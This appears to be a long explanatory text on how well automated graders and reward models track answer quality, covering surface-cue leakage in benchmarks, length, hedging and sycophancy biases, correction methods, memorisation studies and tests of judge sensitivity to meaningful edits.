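The human ceiling is how often careful human readers reproduce the labels. The surface-only predictors are simple programs that see an answer's length, punctuation, formatting, hedging words and short strings of characters. Suppose readers match the labels on 80% of pairs. If the best surface-only predictor matches them on 60%, a grader has 20 points in which to show that it responds to something more. If the predictor matches them on 79%, a grader that also agrees 79% of the time has shown nothing. (Chen and colleagues correct both terms for chance, which these plain percentages leave out.)

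They ran the predictors on four public sets of preference pairs, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Label set | Source of the labels | Pairs | Surface-only agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 3,981 | 54.7% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |

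The first three are benchmarks for reward models, and their labels follow from the role each answer was given when the pair was assembled. The predictor comes closest to chance on RM-Bench, which deliberately varies the style of its answers. For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran the same test on a dataset that some of them had helped build, in which the label depended entirely on how an answer was produced. The predictor was right on 99.6% of those pairs.

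A judge that agrees with MT-Bench's voters two thirds of the time therefore does no better than a program that can't follow an argument. A judge that agrees 80% of the time does better, but some of its lead may not come from judging substance, because a more elaborate program that uses only surface features might also beat 67.4%.

However, the predictors had learned each set's patterns from other pairs in the same set, an advantage an ordinary judge lacks. Chen and colleagues also fitted predictors to one set and tested them on another, which the label formats allowed for only two of 20 combinations. Agreement, corrected for chance, fell to 0.16 and 0.11, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the cues are largely specific to each set, and a judge would not necessarily use them.

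Surface cues predict the labels in MT-Bench and RewardBench moderately well, whether the predictor is given one answer at a time or both. On the same chance-corrected scale, the figures for MT-Bench are 0.30 for single answers and 0.35 for pairs, and for RewardBench they are 0.30 and 0.25. Chen and colleagues describe the sets as sound when tested with single answers and leaky when tested with pairs, largely because they report the two results in different units.

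### How a length control reversed the cue

RewardBench shows how hard such cues are to remove. Reward models often favour long answers, so they would score higher on a benchmark whose better answers tended to be longer. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench's design therefore required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one. The released data evidently don't always meet this requirement, because the better answer is longer in 40.3% of pairs. But they meet it often enough to make shortness a cue. A program that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs, nearly as many as the 62.4% that the surface-only predictor got right using all its features.

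A reward model that preferred shorter answers would therefore score above chance on RewardBench without being any better at judging answers. The control would have worked better if the designers had balanced the pairs so that the better answer was the longer one half the time. Even then, a predictor could combine length with some other feature to pick the better answer, so the designers would still have to test one on the finished set to see whether it beat chance.

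### What raters respond to

Chen and colleagues had expected surface features to predict human votes less well than labels fixed by how a pair was built, because a voter reads the answers. Instead, the human votes in MT-Bench were the easiest of the four sets to predict. Their account of what makes labels easy to predict may be incomplete, or human preference between open-ended answers may itself be largely a preference about length. They say they can't distinguish between these explanations.

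If the second reading is right, we still have to ask whether the voters were wrong to prefer what they did, since a longer answer may explain more. As with the pigeons and the greyscale paintings, a cue that predicts the verdict may be part of the quality, only be correlated with it, or have misled the rater, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

Experiments that deliberately vary one feature can show more. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers generated answers with different degrees of assertiveness and asked people to rate them and mark their errors. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their marking of errors. The second result is more troubling because a check for errors should not depend on how confident the writer sounds. The study also found that overall preference scores captured many kinds of error but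 gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The answers came from models that are now several generations old. If newer models make subtler mistakes in equally confident prose, raters may find those mistakes harder to catch, but this study can't show whether they do.

Raters can also differ because they hold different standards. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani describe a 1961 study in which 53 readers, among them academics, lawyers, editors and business executives, sorted 300 student essays in order of merit. The researchers left merit undefined and told the readers to follow their own hunches. The readers fell into five groups, which put ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording first, respectively. A grader that perfectly matched the average of all 53 rankings would still disagree with each group about some essays.

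Testing companies dealt with this by writing scoring guides that specified what to look for, which made raters agree more. In doing so, the companies also decided a question on which the 53 readers had honestly differed. An AI developer does the same when it tells contractors to put helpfulness first.

### Experts who know the job

Labels from people who know what an output is for should be worth more. *GDPval* (2025) presents an OpenAI test of real tasks from paid work. Industry experts compare pairs of deliverables without knowing whether a person or a model made them. Because this is slow and expensive, OpenAI also trained an automated grader to predict the experts' choices and released it with 220 of the tasks.

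*Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a short note on the results, reports 66% agreement between the grader and the experts and 71% agreement among the experts. It concludes that the grader falls only five points short of human performance. OpenAI's researchers were more cautious. They said they "do not consider it a full substitute" for expert graders, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. The grader was based on GPT-5, a model from 2025, so one built on a current model might do better.

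The five-point gap may also make the grader look closer to the experts than it is. Suppose that every pair has a better deliverable, that there are no ties, and that each expert independently picks the better one with the same probability. For two experts to agree 71% of the time, each must be right about 82% of the time. A grader that was always right would then agree with any one expert about 82% of the time, so 71% isn't the upper limit on a grader's agreement with experts. On these assumptions, a grader that agrees with experts 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time, so it is wrong on about 25% of pairs, compared with about 18% for an expert.

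The assumptions are crude, and the last one probably fails because some pairs are harder than others. Experts may also disagree because the task doesn't determine which output should rank higher, as with the two summaries for a hospital newsletter. In that case, part of the remaining 29% isn't error, and a grader can't be right or wrong about those pairs.

The note adds that agreement is highest on the work of weaker models, which is easier to tell from an expert's, and that the GPT-5 grader agrees less with experts when it assesses strong models from OpenAI. Both facts matter to anyone using the grader to choose between leading models, because the overall agreement figure includes easy comparisons that people could make without it.

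### What agreement licenses

High agreement gives a developer good reason to expect that the grader will match similar raters on similar outputs. That can be enough for a hospital that wants a rough idea of which summaries its doctors would pick, if the summaries come from the same model as the ones it tested. The hospital does not need to know how the grader reaches its verdicts. A grader that often disagrees with competent raters needs other evidence in its favour.

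Even if a grader correctly predicts which summary doctors would pick, that summary may not serve them better. Doctors must be able to see what makes a summary better, and the grader must still agree with them when easy cues, such as length, point the wrong way. The hospital can check the second condition with the labels it already has. Suppose doctors have compared 200 pairs of summaries and preferred the longer one in 140. A grader that agrees with them on 170 pairs scores 85%, while a program that always picks the longer summary scores 70%. The grader could still do not much better than chance when doctors prefer the shorter summary. Its 170 agreements might consist of 133 of the 140 pairs in which doctors preferred the longer summary and only 37 of the 60 in which they preferred the shorter one, where tossing a coin would get about 30 right.

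## Which features of a text do reward models reward?

Researchers test what a reward model rewards by changing one feature of an answer, such as its length, and checking whether the score changes. They also look for features that correlate with high scores across thousands of ordinary answers, but such a correlation is weaker evidence of a fault, because good answers may have those features for good reasons.

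### Style against substance

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-BENCH*, set style and substance against each other. For each of about 1,300 prompts they collected a right answer and a wrong one. In the chat prompts, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then a version with a factual error. They also had GPT-4o produce three versions of every answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings, bullet points and similar formatting. Each prompt therefore gives nine comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one:

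| Right answer | Wrong answer is short | Wrong answer is detailed | Wrong answer is detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Matched | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Matched | Hard |
| Detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Matched |

In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models of 2024, picked the right answer in only 46.6% of them, which Liu and colleagues stress is worse than chance. Comparing it with chance slightly understates the model's ability, though, because a grader that always chose the more elaborate answer would get every hard comparison wrong, every easy one right and about half of the matched ones right. Skywork-Reward's overall accuracy was 70.1%. If that figure is the plain average of the three groups, the model averaged about 82% on the easy and matched comparisons. Style strongly influenced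 its scores but did not determine them.

In one of the benchmark's examples, another reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, although the clause added no information.

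These results describe models from 2024, and developers have since trained reward models specifically not to favour long answers. The comparisons labelled hard in the grid are easier for a model that marks long answers down, even if it is no better at spotting errors. The matched comparisons don't have this problem.

### Length

Newer models do sometimes mark long answers down. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models. Three belong to the second Skywork generation, one comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is a much weaker model from 2023 built on the language model DeBERTa. For each of a set of grade-school maths problems, the researchers prepared a wrong solution averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. They then counted how often each model scored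 the correct solution above the wrong one:

| Reward model | Shorter correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded solution, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The old model could not tell right from wrong when the lengths were similar, but it looked competent when the correct solution was the longer one. The four newer models were right 75% to 85% of the time when lengths were similar, so they had learned something about correct solutions. Padding then lowered their accuracy by 8 to 25 percentage points. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length, which seems to have created a preference for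 shorter solutions. RewardBench's length control had the same side effect. Some of the drop may instead come from clumsy or mistaken explanations in the padding, which a fairly small language model wrote.

The direction of the effect also depends on the task. On the varied prompts of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, the same four models gave higher scores to longer answers, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. This could be a bias, or the longer answers could be better. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made answers to chat questions wordier without adding substance. The models they tested, which included reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, favoured the wordier version about 60% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward model's length bias on one kind of task will carry over to another, or even have the same sign.

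### Hedging, agreement and the order of options

All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers and compared them with wrong answers stated without hedging. The models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong and only one expressed doubt, it scored the confident one higher more than 99% of the time.

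The same study tested for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. It kept only questions for which a reward model had ranked the right answer first, then added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, which is hard to attribute to the difficulty of the questions.

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question affected reward models' scores. This differs from favouring whichever of two answers comes first, which a scalar reward model can't do because it scores one answer at a time. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. The difference was 2 or 3 points on two other question sets, and there was none on a fourth. The newer models tended to favour the first option, while DeBERTa tended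 to favour the last.

### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining the models. Before a reward model produces its score, it turns the text into a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers took the average point for padded answers and subtracted the average point for concise ones. The result is a direction that roughly stands for wordiness. They then removed from each new answer whatever part of its position lay along that direction:

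corrected h = h − (p · h) p

Here h is the answer's list of numbers, p is the direction scaled to length 1, and p · h measures how far the answer lies along that direction. In two dimensions, if the answer is at (3, 4) and wordiness is the direction (1, 0), the correction moves the answer to (0, 4).

In most reward models the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. If w stands for the weights, it follows that

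corrected score = score − (p · h)(w · p)

The last factor is how much the model rewards movement in the wordy direction. For the old DeBERTa model it is positive, so the correction takes points away from long answers. For a model that penalises length it is negative, so the same formula gives points back. (DeBERTa's final step is not a plain weighted sum, but the idea is the same.)

The correction largely closed the length gap in four of the five models, as the table's last column shows. The fifth, Skywork-Llama-8B, improved by only 2 points, which could be chance. The hedging penalty fell from an average of 22.6 points to under 2 points for every model except DeBERTa, which came to favour hedged answers slightly. The effect of option order was harder to correct. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap on maths questions shrank only from 24 points to 19.

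Applying the length, hedging and order corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The corrections may also bring little benefit. When Fein and colleagues used the models to pick the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem, the length correction removed nearly all of the link between score and length among those solutions, but the share of correct picks rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. A bias that is easy to detect in specially built pairs can still change few choices among ordinary answers.

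The correction did not work for sycophancy. When AllenAI's model got a maths question wrong by itself, a correct suggestion from the user fixed the error 96% of the time before the correction but only 28% of the time after it. Wrong suggestions misled the model in 89% of cases after the correction, up from 76%. This may be because agreement with the user is sometimes a fault and sometimes a sign that the answer is right, so removing all agreement also discards useful information.

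The results were similar for stated confidence. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and checked whether the models favoured high confidence more when the answer was correct. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correction raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the full correction cut it from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength version left it unchanged, so users have to tune the method for each model.

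### Lists, jargon and vague claims

An unbiased reward model should score a correct sum above a wrong one, but it is less clear how it should treat features such as technical language, so Bharadwaj and colleagues compared models with people. They rewrote answers to be longer, more list-like, more full of jargon, more flattering to the user or vaguer, trying to change nothing else. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers.

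Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, disagreement exceeded the 50% that tossing a coin would produce. On average, people were slightly less likely to prefer an answer with more of a feature (correlation −0.12), while reward models were clearly more likely to prefer it (+0.36). The three language-model judges in the study, all from 2024 or 2025, chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, whereas people chose it about half the time.

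Lists were different because people chose them about as often as the models did. The models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs and disagreed with people on only 12.6% of these pairs. A high rate of choosing a feature is therefore not enough to show that a model overvalues it.

Some of these preferences may come from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the data used to train all four of their reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The imbalance for jargon is slight, yet the models favoured jargon much more strongly than people did. If rewarding jargon lowers a model's training loss even slightly, training can lead the model to favour jargon more than people do.

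The researchers then retrained the models with new pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference label. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1). But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. These mixed results are probably due to how the pairs were built. The added feature is always in the worse answer, so a model learns to score the feature down rather than ignore it. This reduces disagreement when the model badly overvalued the feature, but increases it when the model's preference already matched people's.

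The majority verdict of three judges on each pair is a noisy standard, so some of the remaining disagreement is probably not due to model error. The judges also chose the answer they preferred without being given a purpose, and a specialist might have preferred the jargon.

### Who wrote the answer

Language models phrase things differently, and a reward model can be sensitive to these differences. Fein and colleagues measured this using 4,800 answers and ten language models. For each language model, they calculated how much more predictable an answer was to that model than to the other nine. An answer that is unusually predictable to Qwen, for instance, is presumably written in a style like Qwen's. They then checked whether answers that were unusually predictable to a given model got higher or lower rewards.

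The correlations averaged about 0.1, or roughly 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked. For particular language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16%. Fein and colleagues call this contamination and argue that it can't be removed along any single direction because style is too mixed up with content. However, the analysis does not hold quality constant. If one language model writes better answers, even a perfect grader would give higher scores to text that resembles that model's style.

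Even a real bias of this size would leave most rankings unchanged. A style bonus of 0.2 points can reverse the order of two answers if their substance puts them 0.1 points apart, but not if it puts them 1.2 points apart. The bias therefore matters most when a developer compares answers of nearly equal quality.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, approached the question through memory. A reward model may reproduce a rater's choice because it has learned a general pattern, or because it has seen that very pair in training. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, separates the two:

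counterfactual memorisation = average probability of the rater's choice when the pair is in the training data − average probability when it is not

Suppose a model gives a rater's choice a probability of 0.95 if it was trained on that pair and 0.30 if it wasn't. The large difference means that the model had to memorise the pair, because its general patterns favoured the other option. If the second figure were 0.93, the patterns would have been enough to predict the choice. But a small difference doesn't always mean this, since 0.30 and 0.28 are also close, so the researchers looked at both probabilities as well as the difference.

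Measuring this requires many copies of a model, some trained on a given pair and some not. Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets, so that every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. They divided the data by person, so when a pair was held out, all of that person's other choices were too. One dataset, PRISM, has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people around the world, and 21 language models wrote its opening answers. The other, the English part of Community Alignment, has about 137,000 pairs from 770 people in India and the United States, and a single language model wrote all its answers.

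In PRISM, which language model wrote an answer mattered more than any other group of features. On pairs they had not seen, the reward models favoured answers from models that people generally liked, and they did much worse when a rater had preferred an answer from an unpopular model. Training on such a pair largely fixed the error, so the reward models had in effect learned which models' styles people usually prefer and memorised the exceptions.

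Judging an answer by which model wrote it is a decent rule of thumb. The reward models' ranking of the 21 language models closely matched people's ranking, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. But the rule fails when a good model writes a bad answer.

In Community Alignment, there were no differences between authors for the reward models to learn, but the models did unusually badly on unseen pairs from people who had at most finished secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these people didn't differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. Nearly all of them, however, had joined in a second wave of recruitment meant to bring in less educated people. The researchers conclude that the models memorised an artefact of how the dataset was collected. Because education and recruitment wave almost coincide, the data can't rule out that these people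 had different preferences, in which case a model trained mostly on everyone else would also do badly on their pairs.

In both datasets, the models tended to favour longer and more complex answers on unseen pairs, and they had to memorise cases in which the rater preferred a shorter one. They also readily favoured answers that did what the user asked, but had to memorise choices in favour of refusals. Memorisation was greatest on pairs where raters had a strong preference, which Verhoeven and colleagues consider a waste, since those pairs should be easy. For PRISM, this is partly due to the training formula, which set a larger target gap between scores when the rater's preference was stronger.

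The experiment probably overstates how much a deployed reward model memorises. The researchers deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one. The finished models were right on only 63% of unseen pairs in PRISM and 69% in Community Alignment. The main model had one billion parameters, and a more limited check with a three-billion-parameter model gave very similar results, but leading reward models are larger still. The findings are also only associations, because the researchers did not rewrite answers in another model's style to see whether their scores changed.

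### One-word answers

One-word answers don't differ in length, layout or most other matters of style. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment that a language model handles as a unit. Each model had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including pieces of computer code and emoji.

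One small reward model ranked "LOVE", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and "killers" and "Hitler", but also "pathologist" and "blacks", near the bottom. Across the models, Christian and colleagues found that words for some groups of people, including Jews and gay people, scored systematically low. They suggest that this is a side effect of training models to avoid harm, perhaps because such words often appear in the hateful texts that raters reject. A model trained on those rejections could learn to score the words low even in texts that aren't hateful.

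The ten reward models also overrated common words, relative to how internet users ranked the same things on a voting site. The models disagreed considerably, even when they came from the same developer, which is a problem for anyone who treats them as interchangeable. When the question asked about the greatest thing, scores varied more among positive words than among negative ones, and a negative question reversed this.

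Single words are an unusual test because reward models are trained on whole answers. A low score for a group's name alone does not prove that a model would score a good history essay lower for mentioning the group. Christian and colleagues found similar patterns in short sequences of tokens, but they searched for sequences with extreme scores, so these are not typical answers either.

### Scores with labels

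Some reward models split the score into named parts. ArmoRM, built on Llama 3 8B, calculates 19 scores and combines them using weights that depend on the prompt. In principle, a developer could look at these parts, known as heads, to see whether an answer scored well for safety or merely for wordiness.

An unreviewed forum post reports an audit of the 19 heads. Only one head, readability, predicted human choices well enough to pass on 800 pairs from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, but 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 on the HelpSteer2 dataset. The post concludes that whether a label looks accurate depends on the data used to check it.

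The forum's filter rejected the post under a rule against text written with language models, and the post's numbers don't quite support its headline. It describes the first result as one head in 19 beating chance, but the pass mark was 65%. Two heads that failed, depth and truthfulness, were right on about 60% of the 800 pairs, well above chance for a sample that size. The count of 18 doesn't fit the pass mark either, because four of the five heads with published figures for those pairs scored between 58% and 64%.

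The broader point doesn't depend on the exact counts, so these problems don't undermine it. The verbosity head agreed with human choices on only 39% of Anthropic's pairs, but it picked the wordier answer in 95% of pairs where people had rated one answer as much wordier and the two as otherwise similar. A verbosity score can measure verbosity well without predicting which answer people prefer. Likewise, if most of the 800 pairs were about avoiding harm, a good helpfulness head could score below 50%, because the less harmful answer is often the less helpful one.

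### When style is part of the purpose

Calling a feature a bias assumes that it should not count, which is often but not always true. A nurse following six steps in order is better off with a numbered list than a paragraph, and the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study seem to have found lists useful in general. Jargon saves a pathologist time but makes a text hard for a patient to understand. A 477-word solution to a simple sum is tedious for a teacher checking answers but may be right for a pupil who got lost at the second step. A reward model that ignored any one of these features would be as wrong for some readers as one that always rewarded it would be for others.

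Expressions of doubt are a harder case because they can be part of the content. If the evidence on a drug is weak, a summary is more accurate if it mentions this. Fein and colleagues assume that a correct answer is at least as good without the hedge, which is reasonable for arithmetic but not for a forecast or a diagnosis. Their correction reduced the models' penalty for hedging in general, which is an improvement only if the hedges reflect real uncertainty.

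A reward model's scores are most clearly at fault when a feature such as length outweighs something that matters more for almost any purpose, such as correctness. Readers may disagree about how long a solution should be, but hardly any want a wrong solution because the correct one is too long, or a false answer because the correct one begins with "I'm not entirely sure".

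## How can one test whether a grader responds to substance?

The experiments on style mostly changed features that should not affect the score. A test for substance also needs edits that should change the verdict. Chen and colleagues, who had found that surface features predict many benchmark labels, tested seven language-model judges with both kinds of edit.

### Edits that should matter and edits that should not

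Suppose a judge marks summaries of drug trials as fit or unfit for a doctor who is deciding on a prescription. A tester makes 20 edits that change only the format, such as writing "6 in 100" for "6%", and 20 that change the substance, such as turning 1.1 fewer migraine days into 11. The judge keeps its verdict after 19 of the format edits and changes it after 6 of the substantive ones. Chen and colleagues describe such a result with two numbers, which correspond to two of the five conditions for a justified ranking:

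invariance S = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same = 19 ÷ 20 = 0.95

construct sensitivity R = share of substantive edits after which the verdict changes = 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30

Neither S nor R means much alone. A judge that passes every summary has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both judges are useless, but averaging S and R would give each of them 0.5. A judge with a high S can also have any R, so developers could stop length, layout and order from affecting a judge's verdicts without making it any better at catching wrong numbers.

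Testers can trade R against S by changing how far a grade must move before they count the verdict as changed. If a judge grades summaries from 0 to 10, a tester might require a move of at least two points. If the tester lowers that threshold to one point, R will rise or stay the same, and S will fall or stay the same. Chen and colleagues therefore asked every judge for a grade, converted the grades into verdicts themselves, and compared the judges at cut-offs that gave each an S of at least 0.90.

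The size of an edit doesn't show whether it matters. Changing "some patients" to "all patients" replaces one word but greatly changes the claim, while rewriting a whole paragraph in a more formal style may not change its claims at all. How an edit should affect the score also depends on the criterion. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, point out that adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but raise a score for coverage if the detail was missing before.

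### Claims that outrun their evidence

Chen and colleagues tested judges on one quality, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They took sentences that claimed only what the evidence supported and had a language model make them overreach. Some edits widened the claim, for instance from one group of people to everyone. Others made the claim sound more certain, for instance by deleting "may". A separate set changed only formatting, formality or clause order.

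A second model checked that the edits did not change the facts, and three paid annotators decided whether each edit mattered. They saw the original and edited sentences in random order next to the evidence, without knowing which was which, and said which one, if either, claimed too much. They also had to quote the words that did so. An edit stayed in the substantive group only if at least two annotators agreed that the edited sentence claimed too much, and 246 of 288 candidates passed.

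In an earlier version of the procedure, a model discarded any edit that didn't seem to widen the claim. It discarded all 12 edits that strengthened the commitment, each time identifying the change but treating it as unimportant. A test built that way would contain only edits that a language model already recognizes as widening the claim, so people had to decide which edits to keep.

On average, the seven judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of the edits that shouldn't matter (S = 0.945) and 32% of those that should (R = 0.319). They responded to substance, then, but missed about two-thirds of the changes to it. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with an R of 0.561 and an S of 0.917. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had the lowest R, 0.093, but tied for the highest S, 0.979, so a tester who looked only for bias would have preferred it to Haiku.

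Some of Haiku's changed verdicts were probably noise, because when Chen and colleagues asked it to grade the same item again, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time. But noise would also change verdicts after harmless edits, and Haiku's verdicts changed after only 8% of those, so noise can't account for most of Haiku's lead.

The judges responded to some kinds of overreach much more often than others:

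| Edit | What it raises | Edits the annotators confirmed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" becomes "all" | Scope | 31 of 32 | 44.5% |
| The claim extends to a neighbouring field | Scope | 25 of 25 | 44.5% |
| One observation becomes a general fact | Scope | 26 of 45 | 35.8% |
| The claim covers a wider population | Scope | 34 of 42 | 29.9% |
| The conditions of the observation disappear | Commitment | 33 of 35 | 37.9% |
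| "Substantially" or a similar word appears | Commitment | 49 of 51 | 23.5% |
| A hedge disappears | Commitment | 48 of 58 | 21.0% |

Overall, R was 0.383 for wider scope and 0.262 for stronger commitment. It was higher for wider scope with all seven judges, although the difference was close to zero for Llama 4 Scout. The two groups overlap, since the judges reacted more often to missing conditions than to two of the scope edits. The last row is the most worrying for anyone grading trial summaries. If someone changed "may reduce migraine days" to "reduces migraine days", these judges would probably give the same verdict about four times in five.

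The high S doesn't show that the judges ignored length, because Chen and colleagues dropped two kinds of edit that made sentences longer. They had planned to include both as harmless edits, but the annotators could not agree that they were harmless. Some of the padding, such as "as is often observed", added a new claim. One annotator also thought that describing a thing more precisely changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so.

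This preprint tests mostly small, cheap models as judges and no scalar reward models. Leading models might do much better. All the edits concern one quality of single sentences, so a judge that overlooks a missing hedge might still catch a wrong dose. Chen and colleagues claim in the abstract that prompting a model for accuracy affects scope and commitment in opposite ways, but they write in the body that they did not measure this.

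### Damaged answers and health advice

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) tried both kinds of edit on five judges in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo damage long answers in 22 ways, from misspelt words to wrong units, and students checked the results by hand. This produced 1,884 damaged answers, alongside 516 answers whose edits deserved no penalty. The study came before the paper by Chen and colleagues, who wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured the sensitivity of judges before.

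On average, the judges failed to detect the damage more than half the time. They did better when they had a reference answer. Sometimes a judge's explanation identified the error but its score stayed the same, so at least some of the failures came from the scoring rather than from missing the error. These judges are several generations old, so their failure rate is weak evidence about current models.

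Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a simpler test on health advice. For each conversation, they took one criterion that doctors had written and had a language model write two answers, one that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the expected verdict on both answers in 37.7% of 493 pairs. Coin tosses would have done so in about 25%.

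The test itself may account for part of this poor result. The model that wrote the answers was as small as the judge, and Bagaria and colleagues mention only a "qualitative check" of its work. If the second answer in a pair accidentally met the criterion, the judge was right not to reverse its verdict. Chen and colleagues had a second model screen their substantive edits, and annotators still rejected about 15% of the edits that reached them.

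### Letting models write the tests

Every new criterion needs its own edits, and people are slow at writing and checking them. Ludwick and Hsiao gave the work to a language model, Claude Opus 5. It reads a description of what a judge should measure, works out what the judge must be able to detect, and writes edits and their expected effects on the score. For a judge of toxicity, it took a neutral report on a neighbourhood programme and added a remark that contained no swearing but compared the local association to "a daycare room". The toxicity score should not fall after this edit by more than a small allowance for noise.

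A judge that gives every text the same score would pass that test, so a set of tests also needs some that require the score to change. Ludwick and Hsiao include "dynamic range" among their six general requirements, which presumably serves this purpose.

They also separate three ways a test can be wrong. The edit may not suit the criterion, the new text may not contain the intended edit, or the expected effect may not hold for this text. If 90% of the tests that reach each check pass it, only 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) are valid. More than a quarter of the judge's apparent failures could then come from bad tests.

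SANE produced 108 suitable kinds of edit across five criteria, while an older tool that relies on a fixed list produced seven. Ludwick and Hsiao also used SANE to rank 11 judges by how well they detect claims that a source doesn't support. SANE's ranking closely matched one based on human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.10 for the older tool's ranking.

However, SANE also uses language models to decide which of its tests are valid. If these models overlook the same things as the judge, they may discard the tests that would reveal the problem. The model in Chen and colleagues' early version did this with stronger commitments. The comparison with human labels is reassuring but covers only one of the five criteria.

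### Rewriting twice

A tester could check whether a reward model favours a cheerful tone by having a language model rewrite each answer in that tone and comparing the scores, but language models rarely change only one thing. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used film reviews to demonstrate this problem in *RATE*. They picked a feature that should not affect the score, whether a review begins with a vowel, and added typing errors only to the reviews that began with one.

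One of those reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and, without being asked, also corrected the typing errors. The new version scored −5.6, so comparing it with the original would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. It still scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites showed no effect of the vowel.

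RATE compares the first rewrite with the second and leaves the original out:

effect of an attribute = average of (score of the rewrite with the attribute − score of the rewrite without it)

The first rewrite removes the attribute if the original has it and adds it if not, and the second rewrite reverses that change. Both rewrites have passed through the rewriter, so a side effect such as correcting typos affects both and cancels out. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

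The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add or subtract the same number of points whether or not the attribute is present. The first assumption can easily fail for substance. A model will probably lengthen a summary when making it more helpful and shorten it when making it less helpful. The difference in length would then remain after both rewrites, and RATE would count its effect as part of the effect of helpfulness.

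Reber and colleagues applied the method to several of the best reward models of the time and found that length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. They argue that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This is a good objection to studies that compare different answers, because the longer ones may also be better. It applies less directly to Fein and colleagues, who padded correct maths solutions and found that newer reward models scored them lower. Only the padded solutions had gone through a rewriter, so having the same model shorten them again would show how much of the drop came from length and how much from clumsy wording.

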